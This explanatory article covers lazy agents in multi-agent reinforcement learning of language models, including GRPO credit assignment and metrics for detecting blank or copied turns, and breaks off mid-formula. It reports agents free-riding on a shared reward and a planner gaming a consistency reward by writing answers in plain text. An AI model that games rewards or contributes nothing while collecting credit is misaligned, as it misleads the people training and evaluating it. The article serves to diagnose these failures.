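# Lazy agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning of language models

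## How language-model agents are trained together, and what "lazy" means

A language-model agent is a language model with a fixed role in a larger system, where it exchanges messages with a person, a tool or another agent. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, engineers have several such agents work on the same task, score the result, and adjust the agents so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. They hope that a team with divided roles will solve problems that a single model cannot. Sometimes, though, one agent becomes lazy, which means that it stops contributing. It sends blank messages or repeats its partner's words while the partner does all the reasoning, and the team still receives its reward.

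The term "lazy agent" comes from earlier work on multi-agent reinforcement learning. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) used it to describe pairs of small game-playing agents, trained on one team reward, in which one agent learned a useful policy and the other learned to do little. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the term to language models in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, after they found a similar pattern in ReMA, a framework for training teams of two.

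### Two roles in one conversation

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides problem solving between two agents. A meta-thinking agent plans, gives instructions and decides when to finish, while a reasoning agent carries out the instructions and states the answer. The problems are mostly mathematical. In the simplest version of the framework, the agents have a single exchange, with one plan followed by one solution. Lazy reasoning agents appeared in the version with many exchanges.

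The question goes to the meta-thinking agent together with a system prompt, the standing instruction that a model reads before everything else. This prompt asks for high-level thinking: break the solution into steps, try several angles, reflect on intermediate results, backtrack when necessary, and at the end confirm the answer with a special finish tag. The agent writes a first instruction, m₁. The reasoning agent has a much shorter prompt, which asks it to reason step by step under the given instruction and to put the answer in a box when told to finalise. It writes a reply, y₁. The meta-thinking agent reads the reply, writes m₂, and so on:

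$$x \rightarrow m_1 \rightarrow y_1 \rightarrow m_2 \rightarrow y_2 \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow m_T \rightarrow y_T$$

Here x is the question. A turn is one message by one agent, except in formulas that count T turns, such as this one, where it is a full exchange of instruction and reply. A rollout is a complete conversation, from the question to the final answer.

The software keeps two copies of the conversation, one for each agent. Each copy labels the agent's own messages "assistant" and its partner's messages "user", so each agent responds to its partner roughly as a chatbot responds to a user. When the finish tag appears, the software allows the reasoning agent one more message and then stops. A checking program compares the answer in that message with the known solution. The rollout earns a reward of 1 only if the answer is correct and the meta-thinking agent's last message contains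 the finish tag. If the last message is too long, the rollout ends with a reward of 0. Wan and colleagues allowed up to 30 turns of up to 512 tokens each in their main experiment (a token is a word or a piece of a word).

The reward does not depend on what the reasoning agent wrote before its last message. The prompt for many exchanges also does not forbid the meta-thinking agent to do the calculation itself, so a meta-thinking agent that solves the whole problem alone breaks no instruction. Wan and colleagues did forbid this in the single-exchange version, where the prompt threatened punishment for any answer in the plan and the reward function applied a penalty of −1 if the plan contained a boxed answer.

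### One model under two prompts

In the single-exchange version the two agents are separate copies of a model, and training updates one copy while the other stays fixed. For longer conversations Wan and colleagues gave up the second copy by default. Both roles run on the same weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and only the system prompt differs. If π_θ is the model with weights θ, and S_h and S_l are the prompts of the meta-thinking agent and the reasoning agent (the "high-level" and "low-level" agents), then

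$$\pi_h = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid S_h, \cdot), \qquad \pi_l = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid S_l, \cdot)$$

Sharing weights was mainly a practical choice, because it let the hardware process larger batches without swapping models in the middle of a conversation. In a small test on 133 problems, agents with shared weights also learned noticeably faster than agents with separate weights.

"Lazy" therefore describes what a model writes when its context begins with the reasoning prompt. The word doesn't imply that the model has a motive or decides to leave the work to another agent, and a model can be lazy in one role but not in the other, even with the same weights. Sharing weights may help prevent laziness by making agents behave identically, and Sunehag and colleagues considered it useful for this purpose in their game-playing pairs. But they also noted that once each agent receives information about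 its role, agents with the same weights have identical policies only when they hold the same role. A system prompt provides this kind of information, so language-model agents that share weights can still behave differently.

### From one score to an advantage

In reinforcement learning from an outcome reward, the model attempts a question and a program scores the finished attempt. Training then makes the choices in that attempt more probable if the score was good, and less probable if it was bad. The score is a single number for the whole attempt, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, and the individual steps are not scored.

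A raw score means little by itself, since some questions are so easy that almost every attempt succeeds. Older methods dealt with this by training a second network to predict how well the model ought to do. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeek-Math model, does without that network. It samples a group of rollouts on the same question and compares them with each other. In the notation of *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), slightly simplified, a rollout i with reward R_i in a group of G rollouts gets the advantage

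$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

The advantage measures how much better or worse the rollout scored than the average rollout on that question. Its sign sets the direction of the update, and its magnitude sets the strength.

A group of four rollouts with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 has a mean reward of 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 if one divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. Dividing by the group size minus one gives advantages of about ±0.87 instead, which makes no important difference.

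If all four rollouts had scored the same, each reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. *RePO* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of GRPO on questions that are far too easy or far too hard, where the group gives the model no signal. Nearly unanimous groups have the opposite problem, because the small spread in the denominator makes the rare result's advantage large. ReMA samples 16 rollouts per question in its multi-turn runs. With eight right and eight wrong, every advantage is +1 or −1, but with one right and fifteen wrong, the lone success gets about +3.9. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this effect a trade-off of the method, while *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats it as a bias. In a team of agents, it strongly reinforces everything in the lone success, including any blank replies.

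So far the rollout could be the work of a single model. In ReMA it is a conversation between two agents, and GRPO still produces only one advantage for it. ReMA assigns that number uniformly to every turn in the rollout, as Zhang and colleagues emphasise, whichever agent wrote the turn. Suppose that the four rollouts of the example went like this:

| Rollout | What the two agents do | Reward | Advantage of every meta-thinking turn | Advantage of every reasoning turn |
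|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One plans, the other calculates; the answer is right | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | The meta-thinking agent solves the problem; the reasoning agent sends a blank, then repeats the answer; it is right | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | One plans, the other calculates but slips once; the answer is wrong | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | As in rollout 2, but the answer is wrong | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The update makes the blank message in rollout 2 more probable, with the same advantage as the real work in rollout 1. It makes the calculation in rollout 3 less probable, including its correct steps. Across the group, blank messages get one advantage of +1 and one of −1, as do replies with a calculation, so the advantages favor neither behavior. Training can come to favor one behavior only over many groups, and only if that behavior succeeds more often than the other.

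Surveys treat this as a general problem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding, in which an agent collects a shared reward without contributing to it, as an open problem, and notes that silent or nearly silent agents receive the same credit as the rest. Free-riding is part of the wider problem of credit assignment, which means deciding how much each agent or turn contributed to a shared result. Credit assignment for a single model involves finding which moment in the rollout mattered, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that for a team, the credit also has to go to the right agent.

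### The multi-turn objective

The advantage still has to reach the weights. It does so through an objective, a quantity that training tries to increase. Wan and colleagues adapted the GRPO objective to conversations. For the reasoning agent, their version amounts to

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_{i,t}} \frac{C_{i,t,j}}{G \cdot T_i \cdot n_{i,t}}\right]$$

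Here n_{i,t} is the number of tokens in the reply of exchange t in rollout i, and C_{i,t,j} is the contribution of token j in that reply:

$$C_{i,t,j} = \min\big(r_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The meta-thinking agent's objective has the same form, but with that agent's own prompt and messages. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

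The advantage Â_i needs only the index of its rollout, because with an outcome reward it has the same value for all tokens and all exchanges of a rollout. The factor r_{i,t} is the turn-level ratio. For each token in a reply, one divides its probability under the current weights by its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. The ratio is the average of these quotients over the reply:

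$$r_{i,t} = \frac{1}{n_{i,t}}\left(\frac{p_1^{\text{now}}}{p_1^{\text{then}}} + \frac{p_2^{\text{now}}}{p_2^{\text{then}}} + \dots\right)$$

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token in the reply, p₂ that of the second, and so on, each given everything before it. The ratio r_{i,t} equals 1 before the weights change. If the advantage is positive, the objective increases with r_{i,t}, so training makes the reply more probable; a negative advantage makes it less probable. The clip term and the minimum remove the incentive to move the ratio further once it has left a narrow band around 1 in the direction that increases the objective, which helps prevent overly large updates. The last term, weighted by β, penalises drift from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Wan and colleagues dropped this penalty in their multi-turn runs to allow more exploration.

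Three factors turn the objective's three sums into averages. The factor 1/n_{i,t} divides by the number of tokens in the reply, 1/T_i (the turn normalisation) divides by the number of exchanges in the rollout, and 1/G divides by the number of rollouts in the group. The symbol 𝔼 is the average over questions.

For example, suppose a rollout has an advantage of +1 and four exchanges. Leaving aside 1/G, which is the same for all, each reply by the reasoning agent has a weight of 1/4. In a reply of 200 tokens, each token has a weight of 1/800. A blank reply contains only the token that ends the message, and that token carries the full 1/4 if the training code includes it in the loss. In a rollout of two exchanges, each reply would have a weight of 1/2.

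Wan and colleagues averaged in this way because averaging over all tokens of a conversation lets long messages dominate the update, and the model may learn to write excessively long ones. On the 133 problems, their turn-level version reached high training rewards in fewer steps than the token-level one, though all configurations eventually came close to 100% on the training set. Averages of this kind can also introduce biases. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* had already found that dividing by response length introduces one when training single models, and Zhang and colleagues argue that dividing by the number of turns favours conversations with fewer exchanges.

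### What counts as lazy

An agent in a trained team is lazy if its turns add almost nothing to the team's result. Laziness is a matter of degree and refers to the agent's contribution over many rollouts. It appears in transcripts as empty turns, which contain nothing or only the tokens that end the turn, and copying turns, which repeat or summarise the partner's message without new reasoning or checking.

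Zhang and colleagues print a short conversation in which the reasoning agent is lazy. The problem was to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The meta-thinking agent did the whole calculation instead of planning. It noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, so it got 2520 instead of 1260. The reasoning agent sent a blank reply. The meta-thinking agent then sent the finish tag, and the reasoning agent answered "2520" without having looked at the letters itself.

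A single copying turn does not make an agent lazy. ReMA's rules require the reasoning agent to write last, after its partner has confirmed the answer, so a closing message that only restates the result is often all that is needed. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a team trained with Dr. MAMR, their modification of ReMA. The reasoning agent found the four points where two parabolas cut a circle, the meta-thinking agent computed the area between them, and the reasoning agent closed by repeating that area, 4√3. Its last message added nothing, but it had already supplied the points needed to compute the area.

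An agent that says little may be economical rather than lazy. In a single-exchange experiment, Wan and colleagues let the meta-thinking agent choose among three actions: split the problem into parts, rewrite it in simpler terms, or say nothing and let the reasoning agent solve it directly. A model with 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) learned to match its choice to the problem, giving more elaborate guidance on harder ones. Silence on an easy problem loses nothing if the reasoning agent would have solved it anyway. Distinguishing economical agents from lazy ones therefore requires problems on which a contribution would have made a difference.

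In the same experiment, with a 1-billion-parameter model (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct), the meta-thinking agent quickly settled on saying nothing for problems of every kind. Wan and colleagues think the small model probably could not explore different strategies while keeping to the required output format, so silence was the safest way to avoid a formatting penalty. They did not test this explanation separately. This silence looks the same as laziness, but if the model is too weak for its role, changing the reward would not give it the ability it needs.

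The model's ability before training helps separate the two cases. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, both agents contributed substantially when they ran on the untrained base model, and the reasoning agent's influence faded only as ReMA training went on. The base model could evidently perform the reasoning role, so a lack of ability cannot explain why the agent stopped performing it.

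## Recognising lazy behaviour in transcripts and training logs

In the ELLIPSE conversation that Zhang and colleagues print, the reasoning agent sent a blank reply when it could have corrected its partner's count. Seven different letters would have 7! = 5040 arrangements. Swapping two identical letters gives nothing new, so one divides by 2! for every letter that occurs twice. ELLIPSE has two Es and two Ls:

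$$\frac{7!}{2!\cdot 2!} = \frac{5040}{4} = 1260$$

The meta-thinking agent in the ReMA team used this method. It wrote that the word has seven letters, with L appearing twice and E, I, P and S once each, and calculated 5040/2 = 2520. But those counts add up to six letters, not seven. A working reasoning agent could have caught the mistake by adding the counts or spelling out the word.

Zhang and colleagues compare this with a second conversation, in which a team trained with Dr. MAMR gets the same question. The meta-thinking agent names the method, then asks how many letters there are and which ones repeat. The reasoning agent spells out E, L, L, I, P, S, E, finds the two repeated letters and arrives at 1260. The comparison doesn't show whether this reasoning agent would have corrected a wrong calculation, because its meta-thinking agent, unlike the first, never gave it one.

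Two transcripts also do not show how often the behaviour occurs. Zhang and colleagues write that the reasoning agent often sends blanks at intermediate steps, but they give no rate. The problem would have been hard to detect from test scores. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the untrained team scored 75.0% and the ReMA team 74.4%, a difference of three problems.

### Silence and swapped roles in ReMA

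Wan and colleagues had already seen blank replies in their multi-turn experiments. They fine-tuned the open 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on about 800 two-role conversations that GPT-4o had converted from worked solutions, then ran 500 steps of reinforcement learning on the harder levels of the MATH dataset. In the main experiment, accuracy on the training questions rose from about 55% to 70%, and the average over seven test sets improved by about 5%. With some other limits on the number and length of turns, the model either repeated itself heavily within a single turn or sent empty responses after only a few turns.

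Wan and colleagues don't say which agent fell silent in those runs, or whether its partner went on solving problems. This matters for the diagnosis because the reward can stay the same or even rise if only one agent stops working. If both stop, neither states a correct answer and the reward falls, which is training collapse.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' training runs, the reasoning agent of a 7-billion-parameter ReMA team gradually lost its influence, and the team's reward dropped to zero after about 150 steps. A falling reward therefore comes too late to serve as the first warning. A team of 3-billion-parameter models collapsed after only 20 steps on MATH, which Zhang and colleagues used to rule out overly difficult questions as the sole cause. They see laziness as a source of the instability because Dr. MAMR teams remained stable. But Dr. MAMR changes both the loss and the rewards,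 so its stability doesn't establish that laziness was the cause.

Length limits can also make an agent look lazy. Wan and colleagues' main experiment allowed 30 turns but limited the whole conversation to 4,096 tokens, which is enough for only eight messages of the maximum 512 tokens. When messages near the end of a long conversation are short or missing, it makes sense to check first whether the software cut them off.

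Meta-thinking agents can also fall silent, as the 1-billion-parameter model did in the experiment with three permitted actions. It had to write its output in JSON, a structured text format, with one field for the action (DECOMPOSE, REWRITE or EMPTY) and one for the instruction. Naming the actions made silence easy to see, and Wan and colleagues could plot the average difficulty of the problems on which the agent chose each action.

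They suspect that the small model was avoiding formatting penalties. However, they used guided decoding, which lets a model choose only tokens that keep the output valid. This should have prevented most formatting errors whichever action the model chose, which weakens their explanation.

A named action is also weak evidence of useful help. In one of their examples, the problem gives the product of two polynomials with unknown coefficients a and b, and asks for a + b. The small model chose EMPTY and left the instruction blank. The 8-billion-parameter model chose DECOMPOSE and told its partner to find the coefficients of the product and then solve for a and b. That instruction added little to what the question already implied, but a count of actions would record it as a contribution.

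Another of their experiments shows why a meta-thinking agent that solves the problem itself doesn't prove that its partner is lazy. In the single-exchange version, Wan and colleagues replaced the meta-thinking agent's usual reward, which depends on correct answers, with a reward for consistency. The software sampled several replies to the same plan and compared their answers:

$$R_h = \frac{\text{number of replies with the most common answer}}{\text{number of replies}}$$

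If five of eight replies agree, the reward is 0.625. If the plan already contains an answer and all eight replies copy it, the reward is 1, even if the answer is wrong. Wan and colleagues got the more detailed guidance they had hoped for, but the meta-thinking agent also tended to include the final answer in the plan. The penalty for a boxed answer in the plan didn't cover an answer in plain text.

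In response, the reasoning agent began checking the solution that the other agent proposed, which Wan and colleagues call a role reversal. They sampled eight replies per question on all their mathematical test sets and counted how often the sentence "Let's go through the solution step by step to ensure clarity and correctness." appeared. It was about 30 times as common as under the usual reward. This count measures how often the agent announced a check, not how often the check found a mistake, and the agent may repeat the sentence out of habit. Still, an agent that really checks its partner's solution is contributing, even if it no longer plays the role its prompt describes.

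### Related failures in single models

A model can produce empty or repetitive turns even when it has no partner to rely on. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an early case. Its method, SCoRe, has a model answer the same question twice so that the second attempt can correct the first. Models tend to keep the second attempt close to the first, and training can end in "behavior collapse", in which the model stops using its second attempt to make corrections. SCoRe therefore begins with a stage that rewards the second attempt and penalises the first for departing from what the base model would have written. This prevents the model from earning the reward by improving its first attempt and repeating it.

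When an agent with a single task repeats its first answer, the later message adds nothing to the earlier one, as in a copying turn. But the agent should repeat a correct answer, so the informative cases are those where its first answer was wrong. For a team, the corresponding measure is how often the reasoning agent changes a wrong answer from its partner.

SCoRe's remedy can fail if the model is too weak. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that the extra penalty on the first attempt caused training to collapse in small models, with the reward converging to zero. The paper hypothesises that these models had too little ability to correct themselves. In support of this, a Qwen model that had first undergone supervised fine-tuning did not collapse, even with a large penalty. The 1-billion-parameter meta-thinking agent may have had a similar problem.

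*RAGEN* (2025), which studies agents trained over many turns, is associated with another failure, the "Echo Trap". Wan and colleagues use it to explain the blanks and repetitions they observed. They say that a reward without detailed guidance makes it hard to tell which of many turns deserves credit, and that the model explores a narrower range of behaviour. Lazy agents learn from the same kind of coarse reward, but in the Echo Trap a model's own behaviour loses variety, while a copying agent repeats another agent's message and may vary the wording.

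Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a failure that is harder to see, which they call template collapse. The model's reasoning still varies when it attempts one question several times, but it no longer depends on the question. They explain the difference with an identity from information theory. Let X be everything the model reads before it reasons, and Z the reasoning it writes. Then

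$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

H(Z), the entropy of the reasoning, measures how varied the reasoning is overall. H(Z | X) measures how varied it is when the input is fixed. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input that produced it.

Suppose there are four equally likely questions and a model picks at random from four stock arguments, whatever the question. The total variety is 2 bits, all of which remains when the question is fixed, so H(Z | X) is 2 bits and the mutual information is 0. If the model instead gives each question its own argument, the total variety is still 2 bits, but H(Z | X) is 0 and the mutual information is 2 bits. Someone who monitors only the variety of answers to the same question would worry about the second model and miss the problem with the first.

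Wang and colleagues trained single agents on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles, web shopping and mathematics. Their estimate of mutual information fell before the success rate did, while the entropy for a fixed input stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, one version of the estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. This correlation is moderate, so a low estimate is a good reason to read transcripts but not enough to conclude that a run has failed.

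Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to questions on which all rollouts score nearly the same. The reward gives little direction on these questions, so regularisation terms, such as the penalty for drifting from a reference model, dominate the update. These terms push the model in much the same way whatever the question. To test this explanation, they sorted questions by the variance of their rewards and trained four models, each on one quarter. Both performance and mutual information declined steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. The explanation doesn't carry over directly to ReMA's blank replies, because Wan and colleagues had dropped the drift penalty in their multi-turn runs.

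Blank replies and stock phrases resemble template collapse, since they fit almost any conversation. A copied message, however, depends completely on what the partner wrote and would be easy to match to its source. Boilerplate and copying therefore need separate measures in a training log.

### What to log for each role

Every measure should be plotted separately for each agent. In the ReMA version of the ELLIPSE conversation, a quarter of all messages are blank, but half of the reasoning agent's are. The final reply should also be counted separately, because it often only has to restate the answer. Without that reply, the reasoning agent's only turn in this conversation is blank, so its rate of empty turns rises from 50% to 100%.

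For each message, the software should save the role, the position in the conversation, the full text and the reason generation stopped. It helps to run the same questions at regular intervals, starting with the untrained model, which gives a baseline for each role. The scores should be split by problem difficulty and by whether the final answer was correct, because silence on an easy problem may be harmless.

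The simplest measure is the *rate of empty turns*, the fraction of an agent's messages that are blank. A message is blank if nothing remains after removing spaces and end-of-message tokens. A message containing only the finish tag is best counted separately, since it ends the conversation. Two other measures are *tokens per turn* and *turns per rollout*. For message length, the median is safer than the mean, because a few very long, repetitive messages can raise the mean enough to hide many blank ones.

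To detect copying, one can compare short sequences of words. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. For a reply y and an earlier message m by the partner, the *n-gram overlap* is

$$O_n(y,m) = \frac{\text{number of n-grams in } y \text{ that also occur in } m}{\text{number of n-grams in } y}$$

A value of 1 means that every sequence of n words in the reply also appears in the partner's message. The measure detects reused vocabulary when n is small and reused phrases when n is larger.

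*Embedding similarity* can recognise a paraphrase that shares few phrases with the original. A language model converts each message into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that messages with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. For vectors u and v, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

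In Dr. MAMR, Zhang and colleagues group turns that express the same idea by comparing vectors from a small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B), with a similarity threshold of 0.9. They chose that threshold for grouping turns and didn't test whether it detects lazy copying.

The *share of new content* measures how much of a reply has not appeared in anything before it, including the question. In mathematics, a crude version counts how many of the distinct numbers in the reply are new. A better version would also compare equations and intermediate claims.

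One can also log a *correction rate*. Among rollouts in which the meta-thinking agent states a wrong answer before the reasoning agent's last message, this is the share in which the reasoning agent ends with the right one. The correct answers are already available during training, so the software only has to extract the meta-thinking agent's answer from its message. The rate at which the reasoning agent replaces right answers with wrong ones should be logged too, because otherwise an agent that changes answers at random could look diligent.

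### The simple measures on the ELLIPSE conversations

Most of these can be calculated by hand. The table covers both reasoning agents and the message in which the Dr. MAMR meta-thinking agent summarises its partner's solution. It uses words in place of tokens. The word counts and overlaps exclude displayed formulas and ignore capitalisation and punctuation. The numbers include those in formulas, but not subscripts or list labels.

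| Message | Words | Three-word sequences shared with the partner's last message | Distinct numbers that are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReMA, reasoning agent, first reply | 0 | undefined | none |
| ReMA, reasoning agent, final reply | 1 | undefined | 0 of 1 |
| Dr. MAMR, reasoning agent, only reply | 77 | 11 of 75 (15%) | 6 of 6 |
| Dr. MAMR, meta-thinking agent, summary | 24 | 0 of 22 (0%) | 0 of 2 |

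Message length alone distinguishes the two reasoning agents. The one trained with ReMA wrote 1 of about 54 words in its conversation, or 2%, while the one trained with Dr. MAMR wrote 77 of about 172, or 45%. The correction rate is 0 out of 1 for the ReMA conversation and undefined for the Dr. MAMR conversation, because the meta-thinking agent made no mistake there.

Overlap does much worse. The reply "2520" is too short to contain a three-word sequence, so three-word overlap is undefined. Single-word overlap with the partner's last message is 0, even though the answer is a plain copy, because that message was the finish tag. It becomes 1 only if the comparison includes all the partner's earlier messages. A practical log should therefore record single-word overlap both with the last message alone and with all earlier messages included, and should mark undefined values as missing instead of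 zero.

The summary in the last row is a real example of a paraphrase that a word-overlap check would miss, because it shares no three-word sequence with the reasoning agent's message. It mentions seven letters, two repeated letters, the right formula and the answer 1260, all of which the reasoning agent had already supplied. The numbers show the repetition more clearly, since neither 7 nor 1260 is new. The repetition doesn't make the meta-thinking agent lazy, as it had already planned the solution and confirming the result is part of its role.

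### Adapting the mutual-information measure to a team

Wang and colleagues estimate mutual information by testing whether a piece of reasoning can be matched to the question that produced it. They take P questions with G answers each and compute L_{i,k,j}, the model's log-probability for the k-th answer to question i when given question j. If the answers depend on their questions, L_{i,k,j} is usually highest when j = i. The *retrieval accuracy* is the share of answers for which this holds. If the model writes the same boilerplate for every question, retrieval accuracy falls to chance, which is 1/P, or 1.56% with 64 questions.

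They also use a continuous version. For a single answer of |Z| tokens, before any further normalisation, it is

$$\frac{1}{|Z|}\left[L_{i,k,i} - \log\left(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} e^{L_{i,k,j}}\right)\right]$$

The first term is the answer's score with its own question, and the second is its score with an average over all the questions. If the question makes no difference, the two are equal and the result is 0.

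This version is awkward for comparing agents whose messages differ in length. The sum always includes the answer's own question, so the expression in square brackets can't exceed log P, and the whole measure can't exceed (log P)/|Z|. With 64 questions, the maximum is about 0.02 for a 200-token message and about 1 for a four-token message. A terse agent could score higher than a thorough one just because its messages are short. Retrieval accuracy avoids this problem, and Wang and colleagues also list a variant that doesn't divide by length.

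Their experiments concern single agents, so the measure shows whether reasoning depends on the input as a whole. For a team, one could keep the question fixed and swap the partner's messages between rollouts. ReMA's multi-turn runs have 16 rollouts per question, and so 16 different first instructions. One would calculate the probability of each first reply given each instruction, then count how often a reply is most probable given the instruction it actually answered. Random guessing would be right 1 time in 16, or 6.25%.

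A blank reply should come out near that level if the model is about equally likely to send one after any instruction. A copied paragraph should come out close to 100%, because it fits the message it came from far better than any other. A high value is therefore reassuring only if the overlap and the similarity are low. The method needs no extra rollouts, but the model has to score every reply with every instruction, which makes 256 scores for one question.

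### False alarms and misses

Each of these measures can flag a useful agent or miss a lazy one. The last column of the table shows which uses have been published and which are proposals that still need testing on teams of language models.

| Measure | False alarm | Miss | Published use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of empty turns | Silence on a problem the partner can easily solve | A one-word reply such as "Okay" | Zhang and colleagues sorted rollouts by blank and copied replies |
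| Tokens per turn | A brief but necessary calculation | A long paraphrase | Wang and colleagues tracked reasoning length in single agents |
| Turns per rollout | An easy problem that needs one exchange | Copying over many turns | Zhang and colleagues compared rollouts with and without lazy behaviour |
| N-gram overlap | A final turn that properly restates the answer | A long paraphrase | Proposal |
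| Embedding similarity | A correction that changes one number | Stock phrases unrelated to the partner's message | Zhang and colleagues grouped similar turns; use as a copying detector is a proposal |
| Share of new content | A careful check that confirms the result | Irrelevant calculations with new numbers | Proposal |
| Correction rate | An error too difficult for the agent to find | Copying whenever the partner is right | Proposal |
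| Retrieval accuracy | A standard reply after a real check | A copied message | Wang and colleagues used it for single agents; the team version is a proposal |

Published criteria for lazy behaviour still leave decisions to the person who builds the log. When Zhang and colleagues compared turn counts over the first 20 training steps, they treated a rollout as lazy if it contained empty outputs or trivial copies of the partner's response, but they don't give a rule for when a copy is trivial. They describe their comparison group as rollouts without empty outputs, which would not exclude a rollout full of copies.

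A sensible way to set thresholds is to have people label a random sample of turns without seeing the scores. The sample should include turns from both the untrained model and later in training, with enough unflagged turns to estimate how many lazy ones the measures miss. It should also separate final replies from intermediate ones, because in a ReMA team a threshold fitted to all turns together would mostly detect the end of a conversation.

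Several curves read together are more informative than any single value. If the reasoning agent's intermediate replies become shorter, contain less new information, and correct fewer of its partner's mistakes while the reward stays level, laziness is a likely explanation. If the replies become shorter but the correction rate holds, the agent may just have become more concise. If both agents' messages shrink or fill with repetitions while the reward falls, the whole team is collapsing.

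Text measures compare what the agents wrote, so even with better thresholds they can't show whether the partner used a reply. A single word can change the direction of a conversation, and a long, original reply may have no effect on it. Measuring a reply's effect requires hiding it from the partner and seeing how the partner's next message changes.

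## Measuring how much one agent's turn changes the next

Zhang and colleagues measure a turn's causal influence, meaning its effect on the next message, by hiding the turn from the model. Hiding a reply that contains a result the partner builds on should make the partner's next message much harder to predict, while hiding a blank reply should make almost no difference.

They use two measures of this kind. One suits finished transcripts and compares everything the model might have written next. The other works during training and uses only the message the partner sent.

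### Blocking attention to a turn

The measure for finished transcripts adapts a method for studying single models. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, wanted to know which sentences in a model's reasoning most affect the sentences that follow. They hid one sentence at a time by blocking attention, the mechanism through which a model uses earlier text. Each layer of the model contains several attention heads. A head gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much information it takes from that token. If q_k is a head's score for token k, the weight is

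$$a_k = \frac{e^{q_k}}{\sum_m e^{q_m}}$$

Setting a token's attention score to −∞ makes its weight 0, and the other weights grow so that the total is still 1. To hide a whole turn, the software does this for all the turn's tokens, in every layer and head, whenever the model processes a later token. The model then can't use the turn, even though its words are still in the transcript.

The software then runs the model over the partner's actual next message twice, once with the turn visible and once with it hidden. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. If P(v) is the probability of token v with the turn visible, and Q(v) its probability with the turn hidden, then

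$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no". The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when the turn is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. If hiding the turn didn't change the probabilities, the divergence would be 0.

Averaging the KL divergence over the tokens of the next message gives one number for the turn. Bogdan and colleagues average the logarithms of the divergences instead, which keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating. The KL divergence is never negative, so it measures the size of a change but not its direction. A turn that lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.1 gets 0.37, the same as a turn that raises it from 0.5 to 0.9.

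Models don't normally encounter such gaps in training, so hiding a turn may disturb the predictions for reasons unrelated to the turn's content. Bogdan and colleagues therefore compared their results with those of a second method, resampling. They generated 100 continuations that included a given sentence and 100 that started just before it, where the model could write something else. They then calculated how the sentence changed the chance that a similar later sentence would appear, leaving out continuations in which the model had only rephrased the original.

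The two methods agreed only loosely. Across 20 pieces of reasoning by a 14-billion-parameter model, the correlation was positive in 19, but the average rank correlation was 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, because resampling is noisy and also includes indirect effects that pass through the sentences in between. Still, correlations this low make the score of any single turn weak evidence. Averages over many turns are more trustworthy, although averaging doesn't remove an error shared by all of them. The comparison also covered only sentences by a single model, so it doesn't show how well the method works for whole turns in a team.

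Attention suppression and resampling can give very different results for blank replies. In the ELLIPSE conversation, hiding the reasoning agent's blank reply removes nothing, so attention suppression should measure an influence close to zero. Resampling would replace the blank with new replies, some of which might point out the second E and change the rest of the conversation. Because resampling also reflects what the agent could have contributed, only resampling could distinguish this blank from a harmless one on a problem that the partner had already solved correctly.

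### A score for use during training

Resampling is far too slow to use on every rollout. Bogdan and colleagues studied reasoning traces that averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations per sentence would require more than 14,000 for an average trace. Zhang and colleagues' training score requires no new text. The model only has to reprocess the existing next message with the turn hidden, and the software keeps one probability per token of that message instead of the probabilities of every possible token.

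Let s_k be the k-th message of a rollout and h_{≤k} the conversation up to and including that message. The expression h_{≤k} \ s_k stands for the same conversation with s_k hidden. Zhang and colleagues print the score as

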